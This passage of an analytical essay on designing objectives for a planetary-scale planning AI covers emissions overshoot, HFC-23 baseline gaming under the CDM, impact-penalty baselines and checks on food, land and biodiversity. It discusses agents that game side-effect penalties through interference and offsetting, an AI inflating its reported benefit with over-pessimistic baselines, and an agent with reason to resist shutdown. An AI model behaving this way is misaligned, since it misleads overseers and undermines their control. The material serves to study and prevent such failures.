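The ceiling did much less to ease concerns about energy crops. Total removal was 1,010 Gt under the strictest forcing target and 980 Gt under the matching ceiling, a difference of 3%. With the ceiling, the world cut its emissions faster in the early decades but emitted more in the later ones. More of the removal offset emissions from the same year, such as those from long-distance transport, instead of earlier emissions.

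This result comes from GET-Climate alone, because the revised DICE doesn't separate removal from emissions. It also depends somewhat on the fuel supply. When Johansson and colleagues allowed 50% more biomass, the forcing target led to somewhat more removal than the ceiling did towards the end of the century. Both models fix emissions from land use in advance, so neither could have shown the land clearing that Wise and colleagues found. Still, the finding weakens the hope that a better deadline will also protect the land. The objective needs a separate rule for land, in addition to a ceiling to deal with overshoot.

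The plans rely on so much removal partly because the models offer few options. GET-Climate can take carbon dioxide out of the air only through bioenergy with carbon capture. It limits wind and solar power to 40% of electricity unless the planner pays for storage, and nuclear power to 15%. For years, many other models offered only bioenergy with carbon capture and tree planting for removal. They also tended to leave out the cost of governing such a scheme, including checks on whether the crops really saved carbon. A planner will use a lot of removal if its one large method looks cheaper than it is.

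The ceilings cost more than the forcing targets. For the strictest pair, the discounted cost of cutting emissions rose from 1.54% to 1.64% of discounted world output in GET-Climate, and from 2.11% to 2.83% in the revised DICE. Overshoot looks cheap partly because these figures leave out the damage that the extra warming would do before 2100.

### Choosing the peak directly

In 2019, Rogelj, Huppmann and colleagues, in *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal*, proposed a different kind of objective. They point out that a target for 2100 can make it seem best to exceed a temperature limit for a while in order to meet it, which is hard to square with the text of the Paris Agreement. Under their scheme, modellers decide three things before the optimisation starts:

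- the year in which global carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero
- the total amount of carbon dioxide that the world may emit before then
- the amount of net removal each year afterwards

Warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. So if other greenhouse gases are also under control, the year emissions reach net zero and the total emitted by then largely determine when the temperature peaks and how high it gets. Net removal after that determines whether the temperature stays level or falls. Rogelj and colleagues tried net-zero dates of 2050, 2060 and 2070, followed by net removal of between 0 and 11 Gt a year. The peak no longer depended on how much later generations removed, and the discount rate had little influence on the main climate results.

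It makes sense to settle the peak temperature first, because cooling from it is slow. The planet warms by about 0.45°C for every 1,000 Gt of carbon dioxide emitted, so net removal of 11 Gt a year would take about 20 years to cool it by 0.1°C.

Rogelj and colleagues do not claim that this protects land. In their runs, the world could achieve net removal of about 4 Gt a year with less than 100 exajoules of bioenergy a year, a level at which harm might be limited, or with more than 150, where researchers have greater concerns. The climate result was much the same, so somebody has to set a separate limit on bioenergy. There was also a limit to how much they could forbid, because the model found no solution in any run that ruled out carbon capture and storage completely.

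Because the scheme fixes much of the path in advance, Johansson and colleagues argue that it defeats much of the purpose of an optimising model, which is to find good trade-offs over time. A single temperature ceiling leaves more choices open, so the model can weigh each gas by how long it lasts. They regard the two approaches as complementary. For an AI with real power, though, limiting the optimiser's choices may be an advantage. The height of the peak determines how much risk people alive in 2060 will bear, and a discount rate seems a poor way to decide that.

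### What modellers say in defence

Modellers have good answers to some of this criticism. Johansson and colleagues say that their pathways illustrate the effect of different targets and are not necessarily politically achievable or desirable. The models assume that all countries cooperate to cut emissions as cheaply as possible, which no government believes will happen. A pathway with a huge area of energy crops can therefore be read as a warning about the assumptions. But if an AI were already carrying out that pathway as its plan, nobody would have the chance to read it that way.

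Another answer is that overshoot may now be unavoidable. Unless the world cuts emissions quickly, it will pass the stricter temperature limits, and only net-negative emissions can then bring temperatures back down. A ceiling is useless as an objective once it is out of reach. Johansson and colleagues ran into this problem with a forcing target of 1.9 watts per square metre, the level that modellers associate with 1.5°C. The revised DICE model had no solution for the matching ceiling, so they had to relax the target. Researchers can easily do that, but an AI given an impossible limit might stop, ignore the limit or take extreme measures, depending on how its designers had written the rest of the objective.

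Some people also defend high discount rates as realistic, since governments have put off cutting emissions for decades. That history is a fair reason to use a high rate when predicting what governments will do, but a much weaker reason to give the same rate to an AI whose task is to do better than they did.

### Questions for any planetary objective

The designers of a planetary AI could put the following questions to a draft of its objective, whether it concerns carbon or disease.

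- Where does the count stop, and what could the AI push over the edge? Carbon moved from power stations to forests in MiniCAM. An AI told to reduce deaths in hospitals could send dying patients home.
- Do the people and machines that carry out the plan work towards the same quantity as the AI? Landowners in MiniCAM followed a tax that was narrower than the target.
- Does the limit apply on one date or all the way through, and what happens the day after? An AI told to minimise malaria cases in 2040 might use a drug so widely that resistant parasites spread in 2041.
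- How much less does a cost count if it comes later, and who chose the rate? A rate of 5% makes almost anything in 2100 look cheap.
- If the AI may do harm now and repair it later, does the proxy require a full repair? The designers should also ask what happens if the method of repair never works at the necessary scale.
- Could the number reach its target because the thing it measures has gone?
- What should the AI do if it cannot meet the target? "Get as close as possible" is a dangerous answer when the objective has left something out, because it tells the AI to spend whatever remains.

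## Choosing the baseline: compared with what?

An objective such as "cut carbon dioxide by 10 Gt a year" is ambiguous without a baseline. Suppose the world emits 40 Gt today and forecasters expect 50 Gt in 2050. A planner that holds emissions at 40 Gt has made a 10 Gt cut compared with the forecast, but no cut compared with today. Claims of harm are just as ambiguous. If a forest loses a million hectares under the planner, and farmers would have cleared two million without it, the planner has destroyed a million hectares compared with today but saved a million compared with what would have happened otherwise.

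Some baselines cannot be changed by the optimiser. Shi and colleagues compared their pandemic agents with the recorded epidemic of 2020, which the agents could not make worse. But most programmes have no such record, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Somebody has to estimate the baseline, often from data that the optimiser supplies. The optimiser can then score well without improving anything, by making the baseline look worse.

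### A waste gas worth more than the product

Chemical companies did this, or something very close to it, under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Projects in developing countries could earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they avoided emitting, or the equivalent in other gases. They sold the credits to governments and firms in rich countries, which used them to meet their emissions limits.

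The companies made HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for Teflon. For every 100 tonnes of it, a plant produces 1.5 to 4 tonnes of an unwanted by-product, HFC-23. Before the CDM, plants in developing countries released this gas into the air. Under the scheme, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it destroyed.

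In *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (2008), Wara worked out what this meant for a plant with a by-product rate of 3%.

| For each tonne of refrigerant | |
|---|---|
| HFC-23 produced | 30 kg |
| Credits for destroying it | 351 |
| Value of the credits at €10 each | €3,510 |
| Cost of destroying the gas | about €90 |
| Wholesale price of the refrigerant | about €1,600 |

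The credits for the waste HFC-23 were worth more than twice as much as the refrigerant itself. Operators normally try to keep the by-product rate low, because making HFC-23 wastes energy and raw materials. With credits, an operator that halved the rate from 3% to 1.5% would have given up about €1,755 per tonne of refrigerant, more than the refrigerant sold for.

### How plants could shape their own baseline

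The regulators saw the danger early. DuPont, which ran a plant in the United States with a by-product rate as low as 1.3%, argued that the scheme should credit only global best practice. Project developers replied that their plants could not match it. The CDM's board compromised by basing each plant's baseline on its own records from the early 2000s. The board multiplied the plant's highest yearly output of refrigerant by its lowest yearly by-product rate, capped at 3%. It also excluded new plants.

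*The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that the HFC-23 programme became public in 2003, but the baseline period ran to the end of 2004. Managers therefore had a year or more in which extra production would raise their future income. Wara found that output at the participating plants grew by 50% during the baseline period, compared with the 33% that market analysts had predicted. He acknowledges that public data cannot show whether the plants increased production to earn more credits or to meet demand.

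Better evidence comes from the years when plants were earning credits. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request to change the rule, describes the same pattern plant by plant. One plant in China and one in Mexico reached their yearly limit early and then went a whole reporting period without credits. Both had much lower by-product rates during that period, one as low as 1.1%.

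That is only two reporting periods out of 162, but the other plants' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Most of them produced by-product at exactly their baseline rate or just above it, although their rates had varied much more before the scheme began. Another Chinese plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its yearly limit, then slowed down or closed until the first day of the next crediting year.

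The baseline influenced governments too. If China had required its plants to destroy HFC-23, they would have had no credits to sell, because they would have had to destroy the gas anyway. China instead put a 65% tax on the credit income. *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Calel's comment on Schneider's article, argues that the perverse incentives come from a deeper institutional failure, which a more accurate baseline would not fix.

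A later version of the rule lowered the maximum by-product rate to 1%, and the European Union and New Zealand stopped accepting the credits in their own carbon markets. At 1%, the credits for a tonne of refrigerant would have been worth €1,170 at the earlier price. That would still have been a large subsidy, but a plant could no longer increase it by producing more by-product per tonne.

Something similar happened at three large projects in Russia under Joint Implementation, another Kyoto Protocol scheme. The projects destroyed HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, citing a study by Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, reports that in 2011 they removed safeguards from their project documents and produced more waste gas than ever before. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities*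 (2015) adds that at least two plants increased their waste gas without a matching rise in their main product. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*, Kollmuss said the data could not prove fraud. But a designer doesn't need to know what the managers intended, because the rule paid for the extra gas either way.

### Did the errors cancel out?

Munnings and colleagues think the usual account is one-sided. A plant's baseline stayed fixed for years while demand for refrigerant grew. Without the scheme, many plants would have expanded and released more HFC-23 than their baselines allowed for. These plants received no credit for some of the gas they destroyed, and this under-crediting could offset the over-crediting elsewhere.

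They tested the idea on 12 projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013, using three guesses about how much the plants would have emitted without credits. The table shows the results for the case they consider closest to the real scheme. The two middle columns are in tonnes of HFC-23.

| Assumed emissions without the scheme | Credited but not real | Real but not credited | Effect on world emissions |
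|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | 118 million tonnes more |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | almost none |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | 503 million tonnes less |

The last column is in carbon dioxide equivalent. Across all their cases, including an idealised scheme without gaming, the results range from an increase of 147 million tonnes to a decrease of 555 million tonnes.

Munnings and colleagues conclude that the errors probably cancelled out. That conclusion depends heavily on the intermediate path, which comes from one expert's view of how fast a single plant might grow. The other two paths are doubtful. The high path applies a forecast for the whole industry to each existing plant, so a plant's emissions nearly triple in eleven years. But an industry also grows by building new plants, which could not earn credits. The low path assumes that plants would gradually have installed equipment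 to destroy the gas anyway, though Munnings and colleagues know of no plant in a developing country that did so outside the CDM.

All three paths also start from each plant's emissions in 2002, when the average by-product rate was 3.2%. If the plants would later have moved towards 1.1%, as one did when it had no credits to earn, then more of the credits were false. The reply shows that over-crediting is only part of the account, and that the projects destroyed a great deal of gas. But the same plants with the same credits either added 118 million tonnes or saved 503 million, depending on what would have happened otherwise.

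### When every project says it is the exception

A baseline can fail even if nobody produces extra waste. Wara describes 24 gas-fired power stations in China that applied for CDM credits by the end of 2007. Each developer argued that without the credits, China would have built a coal plant instead. Each application sounded plausible on its own, but together they covered 17.6 of the 18.4 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity under construction or recently built in China. If all the developers were right, China would have built almost no gas power without the CDM, even though its government was already promoting gas to reduce air pollution. The board approved some of the projects, mostly after sending them back for corrections.

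An AI could produce the same result without lying. If it estimates a separate baseline for each of a thousand projects and is slightly too pessimistic every time, it will report a large total benefit that doesn't exist. Someone should therefore check whether the baselines together describe a believable world.

*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) estimates that about three-quarters of the credits across the whole scheme were unlikely to represent additional cuts, and that countries' use of them may have raised world emissions by about 600 million tonnes. Projects that protect forests have a similar weakness. The developer sells credits for the difference between the trees still standing and those forecast to remain without the project, so a forecast of greater tree loss produces more credits.

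### The UN's current rules

The Paris Agreement created a successor to the CDM, and its standard for baselines came into force in May 2025. The standard requires an initial downward adjustment, for example to 10% below business as usual, according to Scoop's *Key Rules Agreed For Credible Climate Project Crediting Under UN Carbon Market*. The adjustment must then grow each year by at least 1% of the project's initial baseline emissions, as Manila Bulletin's *Justification sought on UN body's emissions baseline adjustment* (2025) explains. A project that would otherwise emit 100,000 tonnes a year might therefore have a baseline of 90,000 tonnes at first and roughly 80,000 ten years later. A draft revision, UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, also has developers make a cautious estimate of business-as-usual emissions and compare it with the adjusted baseline.

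This should reduce over-crediting when the original estimate is a little too high, but it would not have fixed the HFC-23 rule by itself. Ten percent off 351 credits leaves 316, worth about €3,160 at the old price, which is still nearly twice the price of the refrigerant. A benchmark based on the best plants elsewhere would have helped more, because no single plant could raise it by running badly.

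In October 2026, Global Forest Coalition's *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026) reported that more than 130 campaign groups wanted the UN to suspend the new mechanism's first credits, which came from a cookstove project in Myanmar. Their complaints concern human rights and verification as well as the climate benefit.

### Three baselines for an AI

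An impact penalty makes the choice of baseline part of an AI's reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

r − β · d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s the present state of the world, s′ the baseline, d the distance between the two and β the weight. They compare three choices of s′:

- the starting state, which is the world as it was when the AI began
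- inaction, which is the world as it would be now if the AI had never acted
- stepwise inaction, which is the world as it would be now if the AI had skipped only its latest action

They tested all three on small grids where a simple learning agent moves one square at a time. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, and can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. In another, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The table shows the results for one measure of distance, based on how easily the agent can still reach other states.

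| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the customer's food off the belt | saves the vase |
| Inaction | leaves the food alone | saves the vase, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the food alone | saves the vase |

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight β for each penalty and reported the best, so a badly chosen β doesn't explain these failures.

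### Interference: keeping the world as it was

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised when the customer eats the sushi, because eating it can't be undone. The penalty applies no matter who caused the change, so the agent can improve its score by taking the sushi away before the customer eats it. AI researchers call this behaviour interference.

On a planetary scale, almost everything changes even if the AI does nothing. Suppose an AI has to cut emissions and is penalized for how far the world moves from its state in 2026. Scrub will grow back on abandoned farms, rivers will shift, people will have children and poor countries will build cities. All of these changes increase the penalty, so an AI with enough power could lower it by preventing them.

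The starting state still has the advantage that people can record it. Satellites can photograph the world's forests on the day the AI starts, and the AI can't alter those pictures later. It could distort the record only if it had some influence beforehand, as the refrigerant plants did during their baseline period.

### Offsetting: undoing its own success

The inaction baseline prevents interference, because the customer would have eaten the sushi without the agent too. But the vase would have broken without the agent, so after rescuing it, the agent is penalized at every step because the vase is intact. Suppose the penalty is one point per step, and 19 steps remain. If the agent leaves the vase where it is, it loses 19 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt, the vase breaks, the world matches the baseline again and the penalty stops. The agent still keeps the 50 points it has already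 collected. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior offsetting.

A medical version of the problem is better known. An AI cures patients and then, to keep its impact low, makes sure that as many people die as would have died without the cure. The example seems to come from *Low impact*, an undated page on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. A copy on the forum LessWrong names Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, as the page's creator. In the original, people ask an AI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The AI counts the global death rate among the things it should leave unchanged, so after curing cancer it acts to keep the yearly number of deaths constant.

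It is a thought experiment, and a designer who had read it would exempt the death rate. But exemptions are hard to write, for reasons described on the page. A cure for cancer also reduces hospitals' income and increases the population, and people presumably want the AI to allow both. If the designers exempt every later consequence of the cure, they also exempt a cure that copies itself and consumes the biosphere. To separate acceptable consequences from terrible ones, they must judge what is good, which the impact penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

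Climate programmes would have a less gruesome version of this problem. Cutting emissions is meant to bring cooler summers, better harvests and fewer floods than the world would otherwise get. Under an inaction baseline, each of these benefits counts as impact for as long as it lasts. An AI rewarded only for cutting tonnes of carbon dioxide gains by letting the benefits disappear once it has met its target.

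### One step at a time

Stepwise inaction removes the reason for offsetting. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase, when it earns its reward. From the next step on, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so putting it back would count as a new impact. Similarly, the cured patients become part of the world that the AI should leave alone.

This baseline needs a correction for delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. For each action, Krakovna and colleagues therefore run two forecasts, one with the action and one without it, and assume that the agent does nothing afterwards. The difference between the two futures counts against the action. For a planetary AI, these forecasts would have to be very long, because carbon dioxide emissions go on warming the planet for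 centuries.

The correction has a drawback, because some offsetting is good. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a later paper by Krakovna's group, describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind will knock over a vase indoors unless the agent closes the door again. Stepwise inaction penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and Lindner and colleagues point out that the penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes it. A planetary AI that cut a temporary road through a forest would likewise have no reason to replant the trees.

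The 2020 paper suggests going back to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to protect the results people want. The agent would keep earning points as long as the vase was safe, so it would leave the vase alone. Lindner and colleagues have three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects of the finished task. Many tasks have no clear finish. And an agent that keeps earning points after finishing its job has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline that prevents bad offsetting but still permits the good kind.

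Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a compromise in which the AI plans for a limited period and compares the result with doing nothing over that period. It would then have a reason to close doors and remove temporary roads, but not to reverse what it did decades ago. They think the time limit matters because other people build on old changes. If an AI drained a marsh thirty years ago and a town now stands there, restoring the marsh would flood the town.

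### When doing nothing is not harmless

Both inaction baselines assume that an idle AI does no damage. That is reasonable for a cleaning robot, but Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a winding road. If it stopped steering at any point, the car would crash and the passenger's coffee would spill anyway, so the AI isn't penalized for spilling it. An AI in charge of a power grid or the world's vaccine supply would be in the same position. Compared with a sudden blackout, nearly any way of running the grid looks harmless. The designers could instead use a safe fallback as the baseline, such as handing control back to human operators. But Lindner and colleagues note that experts would have to work out a fallback for each task, which is slow and not always possible.

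A second AI can also make the comparison misleading. Arbital's page, which credits the observation to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other stops. Each calculates that its own inaction would change almost nothing, because the other would do the work, so both report almost no impact even though their combined impact may be enormous. Logging companies use the same reasoning when they say that somebody else would have felled the trees. If several countries run planetary AIs, the baseline should therefore leave out all of them at once.

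Weather is a different problem because it is so sensitive to small disturbances that after a few weeks almost any action leads to different storms from those in the baseline. Lindner and colleagues warn that a strong penalty could stop the AI from acting at all, and a weak one might let real harm through among the random differences. Comparing long-run averages would remove much of the noise, though Lindner and colleagues doubt that coarser descriptions of the world fully solve the problem.

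### Who works out the baseline

In the grid experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. A planetary AI would have to estimate this, and if it made the estimate itself, it would be in the same position as a refrigerant plant reporting its own by-product rate. It might not cheat, but if its training rewarded it for the size of the improvement, training could favour forecasts that were too gloomy. Such forecasts would also hide side effects, because an AI that predicted a forest would disappear anyway would not be penalised for clearing it.

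The designers can reduce this risk by having other people make and finalize the forecast before the AI proposes a plan. They could also compare the results with more than one baseline. If a large change from the starting state also appears in the no-action forecast, the AI probably didn't cause it, though someone should check that forecast carefully. If the change appears only when the AI acts, it is either the benefit people asked for or a side effect, and a person should decide which.

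Researchers can sometimes observe the baseline for a health programme directly. If an AI begins its malaria work in randomly chosen districts, the remaining districts show roughly what would have happened without it, as long as mosquitoes and patients don't move between them too much. There is only one atmosphere, so the baseline for a climate programme will always be partly a forecast.

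## Listing what the objective leaves out

The example planner could report that its plan took 400 million hectares, but it had no data on who lived on that land or what grew there. Real climate models produce bigger plans with similar gaps. One of the four illustrative pathways in the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C has energy crops on 720 million hectares in 2050, nearly the area of Australia. The pathway shows how much land the crops need, but somebody still has to work out what they would displace.

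### How researchers check a finished plan

Researchers start with the quantities that a model calculates but doesn't optimize, such as hectares of energy crops, calories eaten or tonnes of carbon dioxide stored. Most of these are totals or averages for large regions, so they break them down by country or small grid square. They then feed the results into a separate model, or lay them over a map of something worth protecting. They compare the outcome with an otherwise identical scenario without the plan, or with a limit taken from other research.

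*A multi-model assessment of food security implications of climate change mitigation* (Fujimori, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2019) checked climate plans for hunger in this way. Only two of its six integrated assessment models calculate how many people are at risk of hunger. The other four give the average calories eaten per person in each region. Fujimori and colleagues converted these averages into figures for each country and put them into a separate tool, which estimates how many people get less than the minimum they need. The estimate assumes that food consumption within a country follows a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of people who eat a lot.

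A small drop in the average can push many people below that minimum. Suppose people in a country eat 2,700 kilocalories a day on average, the minimum is 1,840, and the standard deviation is a quarter of the average. About 7.6% of the population is then at risk of hunger. If the average falls by 110 kilocalories, or 4%, the share rises to 10.3%. In a country of 100 million people, that means 2.7 million more people at risk. These numbers are invented, but a change of 110 kilocalories is realistic for a strict climate policy.

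### Food

With no new climate policy, hunger falls in the models as incomes grow, from 795 million people in 2015 to between 210 and 250 million in 2050. Under a 1.5°C target, between 310 and 540 million people are hungry in 2050. Fujimori and colleagues conclude that carelessly designed climate policies could put 160 million more people at risk of hunger. The range across scenarios is 130 to 280 million, according to NIES's *Weighing up trade-offs between food security and climate mitigation* (2019), a summary from one of the Japanese institutes involved. Anyone who used 2015 as the baseline would conclude that the 1.5°C plan reduced hunger.

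The policy behind these figures is a uniform global carbon price that also covers farming. Farmers pay for methane from cattle and rice fields and for nitrous oxide from fertiliser. They can reduce these emissions but not eliminate them, so some of the charge always ends up in food prices. Competition for land raises them further, as it did in MiniCAM. People in rich countries mostly pay the higher prices, while people in poor countries eat less.

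The size of the effect varies between models. In two of them, about 250 million more people are at risk after 2030, because carbon prices are high and people respond strongly to the cost of food. The modellers capped the carbon price on farm emissions at $200 per tonne of carbon dioxide, so Fujimori and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the harm.

They also estimated what it would cost to prevent the extra hunger under the 1.5°C target.

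| Remedy | Approximate cost in 2050, as a share of world output |
|---|---|
| Subsidise food so that prices stay where they would be without the policy | 0.6% |
| Provide food aid equal to the whole drop in consumption | 0.2% |
| Provide food aid only to people at risk of hunger | 0.01% |

The subsidy is expensive because it also goes to people who don't need it. In these models, when prices rise by 10%, people buy roughly 2% less food. A subsidy has to cover the 10% increase on all the food people eat, but food aid only has to replace the missing 2%. Aid for the hungry alone is even cheaper, but a government would first have to identify them, and the estimate leaves out that cost.

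These calculations are rough, and they don't show that anyone would pay. Rich countries currently give 0.32% of their national income in total development aid, and the food aid would have to come on top of that. Revenue from the carbon tax could cover the food aid, but a planner scored only on carbon and cost would never choose to spend the money.

### Nature

Earlier generations of climate pathways didn't account for biodiversity, according to Prütz, Rogelj and colleagues (2026) in *Biodiversity implications of land-intensive carbon dioxide removal*. They compared the land set aside for new forests and energy crops in scenarios from five models with maps of climate refugia, which are areas that would still suit at least 75% of their present species after a given amount of warming. The maps cover about 135,000 species of fungi, plants and animals.

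In scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, carbon removal takes up to 13% of the remaining refugia. It takes up to 9% in 2°C scenarios and less than 6% under current policies. New forests take more of this land than energy crops do.

An overlap on the map doesn't always mean harm. Restoring a natural forest on cleared land could help the species there, while a plantation on natural grassland would probably drive many of them out. Prütz and colleagues looked more closely at refugia where at least two models placed new forests or energy crops. They judged most of these areas potentially unsuitable, but meant this only as a first indication.

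If governments protected today's biodiversity hotspots, places with exceptional numbers of species, from any change in land use, over half of the land that the scenarios assign to carbon removal would be unavailable, unless people found ways for removal and conservation to share it. Moving a few plantations would hardly make up for that loss, so a planner would need a different plan.

### Water and the other planetary boundaries

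Planetary boundaries are proposed limits for nine processes that keep conditions on Earth fairly stable, including the climate, the freshwater cycle and the flow of nutrients. Researchers introduced the idea in 2009. By early 2025 they judged that people had crossed six of the nine. In September 2025 the Planetary Health Check, a regular scientific assessment, added a seventh, ocean acidification. *Biomass-based negative emissions difficult to reconcile with planetary boundaries* (Heck, Gerten and colleagues, 2018) found that large plantations for bioenergy with carbon capture would ease the pressure on the climate boundary but probably bring the world closer to the one for fresh water. The plantations would also push the world further past the boundaries for land, living nature and nutrients.

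In *Multiple planetary boundaries preclude biomass crops for carbon capture and storage*, Braun, Werner and colleagues (2025) asked how much carbon plantations could remove without adding to environmental damage. They reserved all existing farmland for food, fodder and fibre, then used a global model of plants, water and nutrients to see how much miscanthus, a tall grass, could grow elsewhere. *Little potential for “climate plantations” within planetary boundaries* (2025), a summary from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), gives the effect of each limit on its own.

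| Limit on plantations | Reduction in potential carbon removal |
|---|---|
| Nitrogen from fertiliser | 21% |
| Fresh water | 59% |
| Deforestation | 61% |
| Loss of living nature | 93% |

If all four limits apply and existing forests are protected, the plantations could remove only about 0.1 Gt of carbon dioxide a year. Many climate scenarios include around 7.5 Gt of removal in 2050, often with these plantations as the main method.

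The result depends heavily on allowing no further damage. Since people have already crossed the boundaries for land and living nature, that rule leaves almost no room for new plantations. Rural 21, a magazine on rural development, reports on a study that accepted a "medium risk" to food and nature. The study put the limit for bioenergy with carbon capture at 1.4 to 2.9 Gt a year, at least fourteen times as much. Scientists can estimate the damage at each level of risk, but people have to decide how much to accept.

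Braun and colleagues' result also doesn't rule out plantations on existing farmland. But a planner that moved its plantations there to protect forests and rivers would raise food prices, unless people needed less farmland, for instance because they ate less meat. Each check on its own can make the harm look easy to avoid, so the designers have to run all the checks on the same plan and rerun them whenever the plan changes.

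### Storage underground

Plans that remove a lot of carbon dioxide also need somewhere to store it. *A prudent planetary limit for geologic carbon storage* (Gidden, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) starts with rock basins that could technically hold about 11,800 Gt. It then excludes areas where storage might be unsafe or hard to manage, such as earthquake zones, nature reserves, land near towns and very deep water. This leaves room for about 1,460 Gt, with a range of 1,290 to 2,710 Gt depending on how strict the exclusions are.

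Industry estimates that ignore these risks are almost ten times as high, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that led the study. Filling all 1,460 Gt of storage with carbon dioxide from the air would cool the planet by about 0.7°C. Any storage used for emissions from power stations that kept burning coal or gas would not be available for this.

### How current pathways compare

Modellers have begun to build such checks into their collections of emissions pathways. In *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways*, Riahi, Clarke and colleagues applied several of these checks to 1,595 pathways, about four-fifths of which came from the IPCC's last full assessment.

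| Cause for concern | Pathways with the problem | Pathways without it | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 245 exajoules of bioenergy a year | 256 | 1,322 | 17 |
| More than 100 exajoules of bioenergy a year | 1,278 | 300 | 17 |
| More than 1,460 Gt stored underground by 2100 | 37 | 1,476 | 82 |
| Average food supply below 2,100 or above 5,000 kilocalories per person per day | 19 | 557 | 1,019 |

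For comparison, people used about 443 exajoules of energy of all kinds in 2025. The 7.2 million square kilometres of crops in the IPCC's pathway would supply roughly 130 to 260 exajoules a year, assuming yields of 10 to 20 tonnes of dry crop per hectare. That puts it near the top of the range of pathways, but most of the others also exceed 100 exajoules a year, the level at which Riahi and colleagues become concerned.

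Only 347 of the pathways matched recent trends in energy use and emissions. Riahi and colleagues based their new benchmarks on the 162 of these that also passed checks for feasibility and sustainability.

The small number of pathways that exceed the storage limit is misleading because the count stops in 2100. Gidden and colleagues extended the trends in their own set of scenarios past 2100 and found that nearly all would exceed the limit before 2200. Checking the limit only up to 2100 has the same weakness as a climate target that applies only in that year, because it doesn't measure how much storage space is left for people who live later.

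### The harm that a plan prevents

Modellers can fairly reply that unchecked warming would also damage harvests and wildlife, so a list of the harms a plan causes should also include the harms it prevents. Fujimori and colleagues left the effect of warming on crops out of their estimate but acknowledge that preventing warming could bring substantial benefits.

Hasegawa, Fujimori and colleagues compared the two harms in *Risk of increased food insecurity under stringent global climate change mitigation policy* (2018). They ran eight models of world farming with and without a uniform carbon tax high enough to limit warming to 2°C. Without the tax, warming was projected to reach 2.7°C by 2100. The table shows each scenario relative to a world with today's climate and no climate policy.

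| | 2.7°C, no climate policy | 2°C, strict carbon tax |
|---|---|---|
| More people at risk of hunger in 2050 | 24 million | 78 million |
| Range across models | 2 to 56 million | 0 to 170 million |
| Average fall in food supply per person per day | 45 kilocalories | 110 kilocalories |

The second column includes the effects of the warming that still happens at 2°C, but the tax causes most of the extra hunger. Hasegawa and colleagues found similar results when they changed their assumptions about population and income, and when they used different climate and crop models.

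The comparison still covers only 2050. By then the carbon tax is already high, but much of the difference in warming is still to come, so the balance could be quite different in 2100. Hasegawa and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a case against cutting emissions. They used the simplest version of the policy, without food aid or any other protection for the poor. The table is strong evidence that a uniform carbon tax needs such protection, but much weaker evidence about whether strict climate policy does more harm than good.

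For nature, the comparison is more favourable to the climate plans. Prütz and colleagues subtracted the refugia taken by carbon removal from those it would save by limiting warming, and assumed all the land taken was lost to wildlife. The result was very uncertain but tended towards a net benefit. It depends largely on whether refugia recover once temperatures fall after an overshoot. If they don't, carbon removal late in the century comes too late for many species, and the net effect could be harmful. Prütz told Cannon (2026) that cutting emissions was the best chance of limiting both warming and the species loss it causes.

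### Side effects that help

Some beneficial side effects have little to do with the temperature. Burning less coal, oil and gas makes the air cleaner and reduces the need to import fuel. More efficient herds in developing countries could also provide more food with fewer emissions. Hasegawa and colleagues note that these countries produce 75% of the greenhouse gases from cattle, sheep and other ruminants but only half of the milk and beef.

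Leaving out beneficial side effects can also lead a planner to choose the wrong plan. Suppose it can either replace a coal plant with solar panels or keep the plant running and use machines to remove the same amount of carbon dioxide from the air. If the two plans cost the same, they score equally on an objective that counts only carbon and cost, but the people who live near the plant will breathe its soot only under the second plan.

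Carbon removal could also benefit wildlife by limiting warming. Prütz and colleagues recently estimated that it could avoid losses of refugia of up to around 25%, though the figure depends strongly on how well refugia recover.

### What the lists miss

A check can find only the harms its model can represent. One of Fujimori and colleagues' six models assumes that people eat the same amount whatever food costs, so it could not show an increase in hunger, and they left it out of that part of the study. Another doesn't allow energy crops to use land needed for food. Someone who saw only those two models' results might conclude that energy crops don't harm food supplies.

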